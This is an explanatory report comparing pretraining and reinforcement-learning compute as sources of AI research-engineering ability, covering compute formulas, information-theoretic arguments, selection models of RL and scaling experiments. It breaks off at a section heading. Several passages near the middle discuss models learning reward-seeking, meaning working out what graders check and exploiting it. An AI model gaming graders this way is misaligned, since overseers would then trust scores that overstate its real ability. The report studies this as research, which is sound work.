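# Pretraining Scale and Reinforcement-Learning Compute as Routes to Research-Engineering Ability in AI

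## The two stages of training and how their compute is counted

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text and code. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers measure the computing power, or compute, used in each stage by counting individual arithmetic operations, called FLOP. Until about 2024, most compute went into pretraining. Developers have since greatly increased the amount they use for RL, and over the same period models have learned to do much of the engineering work of AI research, such as writing training code, running experiments and working out why a run failed. It is not obvious which stage produced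 this ability or how much compute it required.

People close to the work disagree about how much each stage contributes. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, say RL is the reason reasoning models have kept improving, including on tests of real software engineering. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, leans the other way in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing the variety of newer methods as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, credits pretraining with giving the model knowledge, later training with letting the model access it, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools) with letting the model apply it.

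The answer matters to forecasters who estimate how much training compute AI will need before it can automate AI research. Most older estimates counted only pretraining FLOP, which was reasonable at the time. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, and much of the progress came from that. But if a model gains a great deal from an RL stage that uses a hundredth as much compute as its pretraining, a forecaster who plots capability against pretraining FLOP will see a jump in capability with almost no increase in compute. The forecaster then has to count the jump as algorithmic progress, meaning a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reviewed the published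 estimates of algorithmic progress and found that none of them fully captures improvements made after pretraining, because developers release too little data on the compute used in later stages.

### Pretraining, the base model and loss

A model starts pretraining with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. At each position in a text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and the training procedure alters the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the quantity to maximise as the average of log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. Every token carries the same weight, whether it comes from a compiler manual or a spam page. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which is good at continuing text in the manner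 of its training data, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

The usual measure of a base model is its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. This is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the true next token of held-out text, which is text it did not train on. A lower loss is better. Raschka uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", "like" 0.25 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.05 after "I really like". The negative natural logs are 2.30, 1.39 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 2.23. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, about 9.3 here, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

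Loss is convenient because measuring it requires no tools or graders, and because it falls smoothly. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describes early experiments in which loss followed a power law in compute, with a small negative exponent, over eight orders of magnitude. However, loss measures prediction, and a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed increase in tasks solved. Loss also depends on the test text, so a loss on one company's private code cannot be compared directly with a loss on another company's web pages.

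### Reinforcement learning, one update at a time

One kind of task that developers now use to train coding models consists of a repository with a bug, a working computer, and a hidden set of tests. This is called an agentic coding environment because the model acts over many steps, opening files and running commands, before an automatic grader checks the result. A common algorithm for learning from it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

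1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, each of which sets a task.
2. The current model makes several attempts at each task, say eight. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the score, is a rollout.
3. A grader scores every rollout. With a verifiable reward the grader is a program, which might return 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
4. The training program compares the rollouts within each group of eight, subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. If two of the eight passed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.
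5. The training program changes the parameters to make the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less so, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. The updated model then generates the next batch.

Two features of this loop affect how much a model learns from a given amount of compute. Every token in a rollout gets the same number, so if a model took 200 steps to fix a bug, the update doesn't distinguish the steps that mattered from the rest. And if all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every number is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, although generating it took as much compute as any other group. Wolfe describes a variant that discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full, which requires more generation but makes each update more useful. Epoch AI observes in an analysis of DeepSeek's reasoning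 model R1 that RL works much better on a base model that is already good. The same arithmetic explains this, because more of a good model's groups contain at least one success.

Developers used RL on language models well before its expansion began in 2024. In the older form, RL from human feedback, the score comes from a model of human preferences, and the main aim was to make answers helpful and safe. That stage used little compute compared with pretraining. The expansion since 2024 has mostly involved tasks with verifiable rewards.

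### Where the boundary blurs

Two common phases of training don't fit neatly into a two-stage account. Between pretraining and RL, developers usually do some supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on worked examples of good responses. They often also include a phase they call mid-training, which continues next-token prediction late in the run on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data that may lean towards code, mathematics and long documents.

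Wang and colleagues make the overlap between the stages precise with a framework in which every training method raises or lowers the log probability of tokens. The methods differ in where the tokens come from and in the coefficient applied to each one. Pretraining uses a coefficient of 1 for every token, as does supervised fine-tuning, which trains on curated demonstrations. A developer can also sample answers from a model and train only on the correct ones, which gives right answers a coefficient of 1 and wrong answers 0. GRPO uses positive and negative coefficients and samples new rollouts during training. These methods form a continuum with no obvious boundary between prediction and trial and error.

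It is hard to tell which stage supplied an ability when the outputs of an RL-trained model are reused as training text, as they were for DeepSeek's released R1. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained a model with RL, collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from it, added 200,000 other samples, and fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set. The fine-tuning used about 6.4 billion tokens and a trivial amount of compute, yet it turned a base model into a competent reasoner. Other developers have fine-tuned on reasoning generated by another developer's model and then done very little RL of their own. In a separate piece on how far reasoning models can scale, Epoch AI concludes that it is ambiguous what should count as "reasoning compute". The narrowest convention, and the easiest to apply, counts as RL compute only the FLOP used to generate rollouts and update the model from them.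 This convention understates the influence of RL wherever rollouts from one model end up in the training text of the next.

### The arithmetic

The standard estimate of pretraining compute takes one line to derive. Running one token forward through the network costs about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and so

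C ≈ 6ND

for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. N here means active parameters. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network: DeepSeek-V3, the base model under R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3e24 FLOP (a 3 with 24 zeros after it).

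An RL token costs more, because the model has to write it first. Generation is a forward pass, at 2N. The training program then runs the finished rollout forward and backward to compute the update, at 6N. With R rollouts of L tokens each,

C ≈ 8NRL.

Epoch AI's R1 estimate also uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but with a different breakdown. It includes 4 for generation, because DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism (the part of the network that draws on earlier tokens) uses an unusually large amount of compute, and 4 for the backward pass, with no second forward pass.

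An illustration with round numbers gives a sense of scale. The model is imaginary, with 100 billion active parameters.

| | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 6e11 | 9e24 |
| RL, 1 million rollouts of 30,000 tokens | 30 billion | 8e11 | 2.4e22 |
| RL, 375 million rollouts of 30,000 tokens | 11.25 trillion | 8e11 | 9e24 |

A million rollouts of 30,000 tokens each use 0.3% as much compute as pretraining, and matching pretraining would take about 375 million. Model size N cancels out of the comparison, so RL matches pretraining when R = 0.75 D/L, where R is the number of rollouts, D is the number of pretraining tokens and L is the number of tokens per rollout. If rollouts were ten times as long, 37.5 million would be enough. Developers may run out of tasks before they run out of compute. A developer with 100,000 distinct coding environments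 would have to run each one 3,750 times to reach 375 million rollouts, and Epoch AI lists the supply of hard, suitable problems among the things that could stall the scaling of RL.

These formulas are rough, and they are least accurate for long rollouts because they leave out attention, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Epoch AI estimates that attention uses as much compute as the parameters at around 5,000 tokens of context in DeepSeek-V3, but only at around 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B. A 30,000-token rollout could therefore take well over 8N per token on one architecture and not much over 8N on another. Discarded rollouts lower the average, since they use compute for generation but not for training. If half are discarded, the average is 5N.

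Compute totals also depend on which activities are included. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to models above certain compute thresholds, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out one official method of counting. For the most capable models, the total covers pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a parent model whose outputs the new model learns from. A model can therefore learn skills from an RL-trained parent without its total including the parent's training FLOP.

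Compute counts normally exclude experiments, which omits a lot of compute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending before going public. Epoch AI compared it with the estimated cost of their published models and found that final training runs used only a minority of the compute.

### Why GPU-hours give a different answer

Developers pay for time on chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and some of them report GPU-hours instead of FLOP. The conversion in the annex to the European Commission's guidelines is simple:

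FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves, and it differs between the stages. In pretraining the whole text is available in advance, so a chip can process thousands of positions at once. In generation each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every new token, which leaves most of its arithmetic units idle. Processing many rollouts in parallel helps, up to a point. Chips also sit idle when short rollouts finish before long ones and while rollouts are being graded. Rigby points out in *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, a set of notes on a post by Jack Morris, that compiling code and running unit tests can shift the bottleneck from the GPU to the CPU.

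Suppose, again with invented figures, that pretraining and RL updates both run at 40% utilisation and generation runs at 5%. Generation is only a quarter of the RL arithmetic but takes nearly three quarters of the RL chip time. An RL FLOP then takes, on average, 2.75 times as many GPU-hours as a pretraining FLOP, so RL matches pretraining in GPU-hours at about 136 million rollouts instead of 375 million.

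Epoch AI ran a version of this check on R1. It estimated that DeepSeek-V3's pretraining ran at about 23% utilisation, and that RL would have had to run at around 5% for the two stages to use the same number of GPU-hours, which it judged unrealistic. However, R1's rollouts averaged about 4,000 tokens, and utilisation could plausibly be lower in an environment that spends minutes on each test suite. Comparing FLOP with GPU-hours can also expose a bad estimate. Epoch AI assumed a batch size to arrive at 6e23 FLOP for R1's first RL phase, but Wolfe quotes 100,000 GPU-hours for that phase, in which DeepSeek's chips could have done at most 5.4e23 FLOP at the peak rate Epoch AI used.

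Neither unit measures elapsed time, which is a further constraint. At 50 tokens a second, a 30,000-token rollout takes ten minutes. If each update has to wait for rollouts from the model produced by the previous update, generation alone would take about a week for a thousand updates, no matter how many chips the developer owned. Developers can overlap generation and training, but they then train on rollouts from a slightly outdated model.

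### Research engineering and research judgment

AI research requires at least two skills, and the two stages of training may not develop them equally. Research-engineering ability is skill at implementing, running, debugging and improving machine-learning experiments. A good research engineer can get a method from a paper working on a cluster, notice that the loss is diverging and find the bad learning rate. Research judgment is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing when feedback is slow or unclear. A researcher with good judgment might abandon a line of work that still produces publishable results, or correctly predict which small-scale result will hold at a thousand times the compute.

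Engineering tasks are fairly easy to turn into environments with verifiable rewards because their results can usually be measured, such as whether code runs or how fast a model trains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Models may still learn some of the judgment this requires from pretraining, since the text includes papers, referee reports and long arguments about what to try next, and a good predictor of such text presumably picks up something from them. Engineering and judgment also overlap in practice, since anyone debugging a run that fails after two days has to decide which possible cause to test first.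 Still, evidence that RL has improved a model's engineering is weak evidence about its judgment.

### Two yardsticks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for general capability. No single benchmark can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because older tests become too easy and newer ones were too hard for earlier models. The ECI can link them because most models have taken several of the same tests as models released around the same time. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A point has no meaning outside the scale and does not stand for a fixed multiple of compute. For leading models of mid-2026, the 90% confidence intervals span about six points, so small gaps between rivals are weak evidence that one is more capable. Because the index measures general capability,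 a model can also raise its score by improving at things that have little to do with research.

Time horizon is a measure closer to research-engineering work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, takes tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do many of them to find out how long each takes. For each model it then fits a curve to the chance of success, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human working time and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The fitted h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and that the human times are those of a capable newcomer, who is slower than someone who knows the codebase.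 The estimates have historically been uncertain by a factor of about two either way, and they get less precise as models run out of tasks hard enough to fail. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, revised the measure again in November, with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says that anything a program can grade can also serve as an RL environment, so it is hard to build a gradable test that does not overestimate how models perform on real work.

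## Theory: how much a model can learn per unit of compute in each stage

Pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, while in RL a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before a grader returns a single pass or fail. In an article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this difference that the move to RL cuts the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. RL has improved coding models a great deal, even though Ord's estimate, taken at face value, makes it an unlikely source of research-engineering ability. Either the amount of information matters less than it seems to, or the models needed very little of it.

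### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that knows how common each token is has about 11 bits left to learn from each one. Late in pretraining, the model can also use the preceding text to predict the next token, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain. As a rough check, he divides the roughly 30 trillion bits that GPT-4 can store in its trillion parameters by its roughly 10 trillion training tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

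A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information, however long the rollout. Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable rollout length for early reasoning models, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For agents attempting tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses a million output tokens, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token.

A rollout of 30,000 tokens falls between these cases. One bit spread over it is 0.000033 bits per token, about 90,000 times less than in pretraining. Each RL token also takes 8 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 in pretraining, so the gap per FLOP is about 120,000 times. A million such rollouts carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, while pretraining on 15 trillion tokens at 3 bits each comes to 5.6 terabytes.

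The gap is even wider when measured per GPU-hour. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes RL as "doubly inefficient" because generating the rollouts is also slow. With generation at 5% utilisation and everything else at 40%, as before, the gap is a factor of about 330,000.

### How a better base model makes RL cheaper

One bit per rollout is the best case, and it requires a task that the model passes half the time. At a pass rate p, the most that a pass-or-fail score can carry is

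H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the model almost always fails, another failure carries almost no information because it was expected. The table applies the formula to 30,000-token rollouts. It also gives the share of eight-rollout groups that contain both a pass and a failure, since the other groups give GRPO no training signal.

| Pass rate | Most bits per rollout | Groups of eight with both outcomes | Pretraining's advantage per FLOP |
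|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.8% | 10 million |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% | 1.5 million |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% | 260,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 99% | 120,000 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 57% | 260,000 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% | 1.5 million |

A base model that passes 10% of the time gets about 40 times as much information from each rollout as one that passes 0.1% of the time. On long tasks, a modest improvement in the base model can raise the pass rate by that much or nearly that much. Suppose fixing a bug takes 20 steps and the model must get every one right. At 80% reliability per step, it succeeds about 1% of the time, and at 90%, about 12%. Halving the error rate per step therefore raises the information per rollout about sixfold.

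This makes it hard to tell how much each stage contributed. If more pretraining raises a model's pass rate from 0.1% to 10%, and RL then raises it to 80%, most of the improvement occurs during RL, but the same RL budget might have achieved almost nothing on the weaker base model. Developers can get some of the benefit of more pretraining by starting RL on easier tasks and making them harder as the model improves, but the base model still has to pass some of the easier tasks.

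The information falls again at high pass rates. Ord notes that this is awkward for uses that need better than 99% reliability, because the model has to keep practising tasks it already does well.

When successes are rare, a worked example gives a model much more information than a score on one of its own attempts. If the model would produce a correct answer 1% of the time, showing it that answer can convey up to 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as the score. This helps explain why DeepSeek's fine-tuning on RL-generated reasoning needed so little compute. RL had already found the successful rollouts, and the fine-tuned model could learn from every token in them.

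### What a bit is worth

All these figures are upper bounds on what a model could learn, and the bound for pretraining is probably looser than the one for reinforcement learning. Late in pretraining, much of the remaining loss comes from unpredictable choices in the text, such as which of three equally sensible variable names a programmer used. More training can't remove this part of the loss, and the model learns little of use from it.

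The bits also differ in value. Ord raises this point against his own argument, noting that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. Whether a patch passed its tests is nearly always relevant to writing patches. Most of those 5.6 terabytes are about something other than research engineering, though it is hard to say how much of that other material the model needed to read an error message or guess what a colleague's function was for.

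RL also shows which mistakes the model itself tends to make, which text written before the model existed can't do. Public repositories mostly hold code that somebody has already fixed. In an RL rollout, the model may guess wrongly why a training loss diverged and then try something else, and its score depends on whether it recovers.

More detailed scoring narrows the gap a little. If a grader reports how many of 20 tests passed, the score has 21 possible values and can carry up to 4.4 bits. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits even from scores with many more levels. A few bits is still very little information when spread over 30,000 tokens.

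Ord thinks RL has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became far better than people at single games, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining, in contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically targeted. He therefore expects RL-heavy models to improve most on the kinds of tasks their developers train them on and to gain fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. If he is right, RL's low information per FLOP is a small obstacle to research engineering, which developers can target directly, and a larger one to research judgment.

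### Whether the gap gets worse with scale

A large inefficiency doesn't by itself mean that RL scales badly. Suppose a model's score rises as a + b log C with training compute C, and suppose RL wastes all but one part in k of its compute. The score becomes

a + b log(C/k) = (a − b log k) + b log C.

The curve is lower but has the same slope b. If k is 10,000, a developer needs 10,000 times the compute to reach any given score, but each tenfold increase in compute still raises the score by as much as it would without the waste. The slope becomes shallower only if the inefficiency grows as training continues.

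Ord accepts this and replies that it does grow, because rollouts get longer. During the RL that produced DeepSeek's R1, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over about 8,000 training steps, an increase of roughly one token per step. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only about ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if rollout length stayed fixed.

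The reply is sound, but a halved slope is a much milder penalty than a factor of a million suggests, and milder than the one Ord infers from benchmark results. The penalty also depends on rollout length, which developers can partly control by limiting it or rewarding shorter solutions, although a month-long research project will never fit in a few thousand tokens. Efficiency can also decline because the model passes nearly every task, or because it has seen each task so often that it is learning the quirks of the training set. More and harder environments would help with both problems. Developers who scale RL compute faster than their supply of tasks should expect a worse slope than those who scale both together.

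### Choosing among strategies the model already has

Another line of theory treats RL as selection, in roughly the biologist's sense. Attempts vary, the grader favours some of them, and whatever the favoured attempts have in common spreads. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) writes this down for GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of rollouts and has an average advantage Ā (its score relative to the rest of the group, in standard deviations), one batch of training changes the logarithm of its weight by

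Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. A debugging habit that appears in 2% of rollouts with an advantage of 0.5 gets the same push as one that appears in 1% with an advantage of 1. The report's team fitted the constant to a single run and used it to forecast other reward gains from the checkpoint that existed before RL began.

When applied to the reward itself, the equation implies that the reward improves at a rate proportional to the spread of scores within a group. For pass-or-fail tasks in groups of eight, the average spread is 0.46 at a 50% pass rate and 0.026 at 1%, so reward should climb about 18 times faster at 50%. This agrees with the information argument about the value of a stronger starting model, but doesn't require counting bits. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the reward levels off at the starting model's pass@k, the share of tasks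 it can solve at least once in k attempts.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which selection changes a trait's average level according to how the trait covaries with success. In a toy policy small enough to calculate exactly, traits spread if they correlated positively with reward and declined if they correlated negatively, as the equation requires. The equation also implies that selection cannot act on a trait that no rollout has until exploration produces an example, because an absent trait cannot covary with anything.

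*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea furthest. They compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version they had trained by RL on mathematics. Each model answered 240 questions 16 times. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the RL model. About 13% of the RL model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. However, 16 samples would easily miss an approach that the base model uses once in a hundred attempts.

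To explain the narrowing, Cheng and colleagues split each answer into two choices. The model first picks a strategy z for a problem x, and then produces an answer y using that strategy:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z).

RL raises the probability of strategies that work on the training problems. A change made on one problem carries over to another in proportion to the overlap between the model's internal features for the two. Under the paper's assumptions, only the strategies with the most support from related training problems remain at the end of training, and their relative probabilities are the same as in the base model.

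Suppose that a base model faced with a crashed training run reads the error trace 20% of the time, adds print statements 5% of the time and rewrites the script 75% of the time. Reading the trace and adding print statements each solve the same number of related training tasks, and rewriting solves fewer. RL then eliminates rewriting, so the model reads the trace 80% of the time and adds print statements 20% of the time. The same training can raise or lower success on a new crash, depending on what the crash requires. If only reading the trace solves it, and the model always reads the trace competently, success rises from 20% to 80%. If it needs a rewrite, success falls from 75% to zero.

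This largely explains how 125 kilobytes could matter so much. Writing a debugging method into a network from scratch might take an enormous amount of information, but picking one of a thousand methods the network already has takes only about 10 bits. In this account, pretraining supplies the methods and RL makes the model use the right ones. A model that always uses the right method is a far better engineer than one that does so one time in five.

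If a model starts solving a task within 1,024 attempts after RL, that does not necessarily mean RL taught it a new method. A base model that solves a task once in 5,000 attempts has about a 19% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If RL raises the rate to one in 200 by making the same method more frequent, that chance becomes 99%. Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting alone can raise or lower coverage over many attempts.

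They also derive two formulas that other researchers fit to RL results, one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute and one that bends towards a plateau. Both are good approximations over a limited stretch of training, so extrapolating from either requires caution. The derivation uses a single training problem and treats elapsed training time as compute, so it does not account for the lengthening rollouts discussed in Ord's reply.

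A bigger limitation is that the theory assumes a fixed library of strategies that RL can't add to. The proofs therefore show that selecting among existing strategies is enough to produce the observed patterns, but they don't settle whether real training also combines old strategies into new ones. The theory also barely covers improvements in carrying out a strategy, which matter in engineering, where knowing that one should bisect a regression is easier than doing it.

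### Why the variety of environments matters

In Cheng and colleagues' result, the surviving strategies are those that work on the largest number of related training problems. Adding different problems therefore changes which strategies survive, even if the total number of rollouts stays the same.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines more generally why some traits become more common during RL. Apollo tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and the paper focuses mainly on how undesirable traits spread. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind such changes, and the researchers tested it across RL pipelines.

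Variety can act as a pressure of this kind even at fixed compute, as a simplified calculation with invented numbers shows. A developer divides B rollouts evenly among E environments. In each environment, a trick that works only there competes with a general habit that works everywhere. The two start out equally common, but the trick has five times the advantage. The trick's growth is proportional to 5B/E. The habit collects B/E from the same environment, plus a fraction τ of B/E from each of the others, because practice in one place partly carries over to the rest. The habit grows faster when

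1 + (E − 1)τ > 5.

If 5% of the practice carries over between environments, the habit grows faster than the tricks only when there are more than 81 environments. With 20 environments, the tricks grow about two and a half times as fast as the habit. With 200, the habit grows more than twice as fast as the tricks. B cancels out, so this change requires no extra compute. Adding environments reduces the number of rollouts that reinforce each trick, while all the rollouts still reinforce the habit.

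*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, uses a toy model to argue that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely. Reward-seeking is the habit of reasoning about how the grader will score a task and acting on the answer. In a single environment, it takes over only if it starts out more effective than the method specific to that environment or improves faster. With more environments, transfer between them makes it grow faster. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over, and this relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The model trains until learning stops, so it doesn't hold compute fixed, and its author describes several of the assumptions as unrealistic. The prediction also requires the habit to transfer reasonably well, which researchers would have to measure.

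This mechanism is not specific to reward-seeking. One reader of *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic also generalises well. In research engineering, varied environments should favour general habits over memorised fixes for particular repositories. These habits would include reading the whole error message, running a small test before an expensive job and changing one thing at a time. This qualifies Ord's expectation that RL will produce narrow skills, because how broadly a model learns depends on the breadth of the tasks as well as the number of bits. Two RL runs with the same FLOP can therefore produce models with quite different engineering skills if one developer reused 100 environments and the other built 10,000.

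Working out what the grader checks also increases reward in nearly every environment with an automatic grader. RL across varied environments could therefore raise a model's scores on new coding tests by improving both its engineering and its ability to guess what the tests check.

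## Experiments on how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute

Only experiments can show whether RL keeps improving performance as developers use more compute, and how soon the gains run out. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public experiment on this question. It found that performance levels off, and that the level it reaches depends partly on the training setup. The experiment used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for a single run, mostly to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems.

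### The ScaleRL curve

The problems came from Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The researchers set aside 1,000 at random as a test set and trained on the rest. Every 100 updates, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the researchers recorded the average pass rate. Extra compute meant more passes through the same training problems, so the results show how a fixed model learns from a fixed set of tasks.

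Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, which the study measured in GPU-hours.
- R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
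- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

In an illustrative model with R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, the pass rate is 0.400 at C = C_mid, 0.564 at ten times that compute, and 0.596 at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase adds about 16 percentage points and the second adds about 3.

B determines how much compute separates the start of the climb from the plateau. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times at B = 1 and 9 times at B = 2. Most of the fitted values in the study lie between 1.6 and 2.1, so most of the gain comes within roughly a tenfold increase in compute.

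The 100,000-hour run tested whether the curve could predict results in advance. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the later results fell close to the extrapolation. The test was easier than its scale suggests because, according to the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end. The second 50,000 GPU-hours therefore added at most three percentage points to its score, so a forecast of no further progress would have been nearly right.

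The run did support using a sigmoid rather than the power laws that researchers usually fit to pretraining. The sigmoid fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate flattened near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solved everything. The power law gave the right ceiling only when the researchers fitted it to the late part of the run, where the flattening was already visible.

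### Which choices raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part of a standard GRPO-like recipe at a time. Some changes raised the ceiling a great deal. The largest gain, from 0.52 to 0.61, came from using 32-bit precision in the model's final layer. Different software generates the rollouts and computes the updates, so the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The size of each update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, and the 32-bit precision reduced the mismatch between them.

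Using a different loss function, CISPO, also raised performance. GRPO and the related method DAPO ignore a token in the update once its probability has moved too far, while CISPO limits the token's weight but keeps it in the update. Skipping uninformative problems also helped, both by leaving out groups in which every rollout got the same score and by permanently dropping problems that the model passed at least 90% of the time.

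Other changes mainly affected how quickly performance improved. In PipelineRL, some chips keep generating rollouts while others update the model, and the generating chips switch to the new parameters partway through a rollout. This reduced idle time and made the curve steeper but had little effect on where it levelled off. The choice of methods for averaging the loss over rollouts and normalising the scores made smaller differences.

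The researchers combined the best options into a recipe they call ScaleRL, which also cuts off overlong reasoning and prompts the model to answer. They then reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. Most of the differences in ceiling disappeared, and nearly all the variants levelled off within 0.02 of one another, about the margin of error they estimated from three identical runs. Going back to the DAPO loss, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling. The precision fix also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this setting, although it still helped a larger one.

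The most likely explanation is that unstable training caused some of the early "ceilings", and that several fixes could prevent it. Runs tended to deteriorate once the length limit cut off 10–15% of rollouts, and these cutoffs made a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. A plateau in a published RL run is therefore weak evidence that the base model has reached its limit, unless the developers have ruled out such problems.

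Some choices changed the performance ceiling even with the full recipe. The table gives the fitted values, and its last column is calculated from B.

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Compute multiple from 10% to 90% of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 10 |
| 8B, rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 10 |
| 8B, larger batches | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 13 |
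| 17Bx16 mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 14 |
| 8B trained on mathematics and code, code results | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 | 56 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches each raised the performance ceiling by 3.5 points, but each also made the model take more than four times as long to get halfway to it. A developer comparing recipes on a small compute budget would have rejected both. The curve for code is much shallower than the curves for mathematics, so gains in programming started early and then came slowly. The code curve comes from a single joint run on programming problems with unit tests, and it may not apply to other kinds of coding.

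Gains on the held-out problems also did not always carry over to other benchmarks. With small batches, the model kept improving on test problems from the Polaris collection after its scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. The sigmoid describes how well a model learns a particular distribution of problems, and performance on other problems can level off earlier.

### Larger models and longer pretraining

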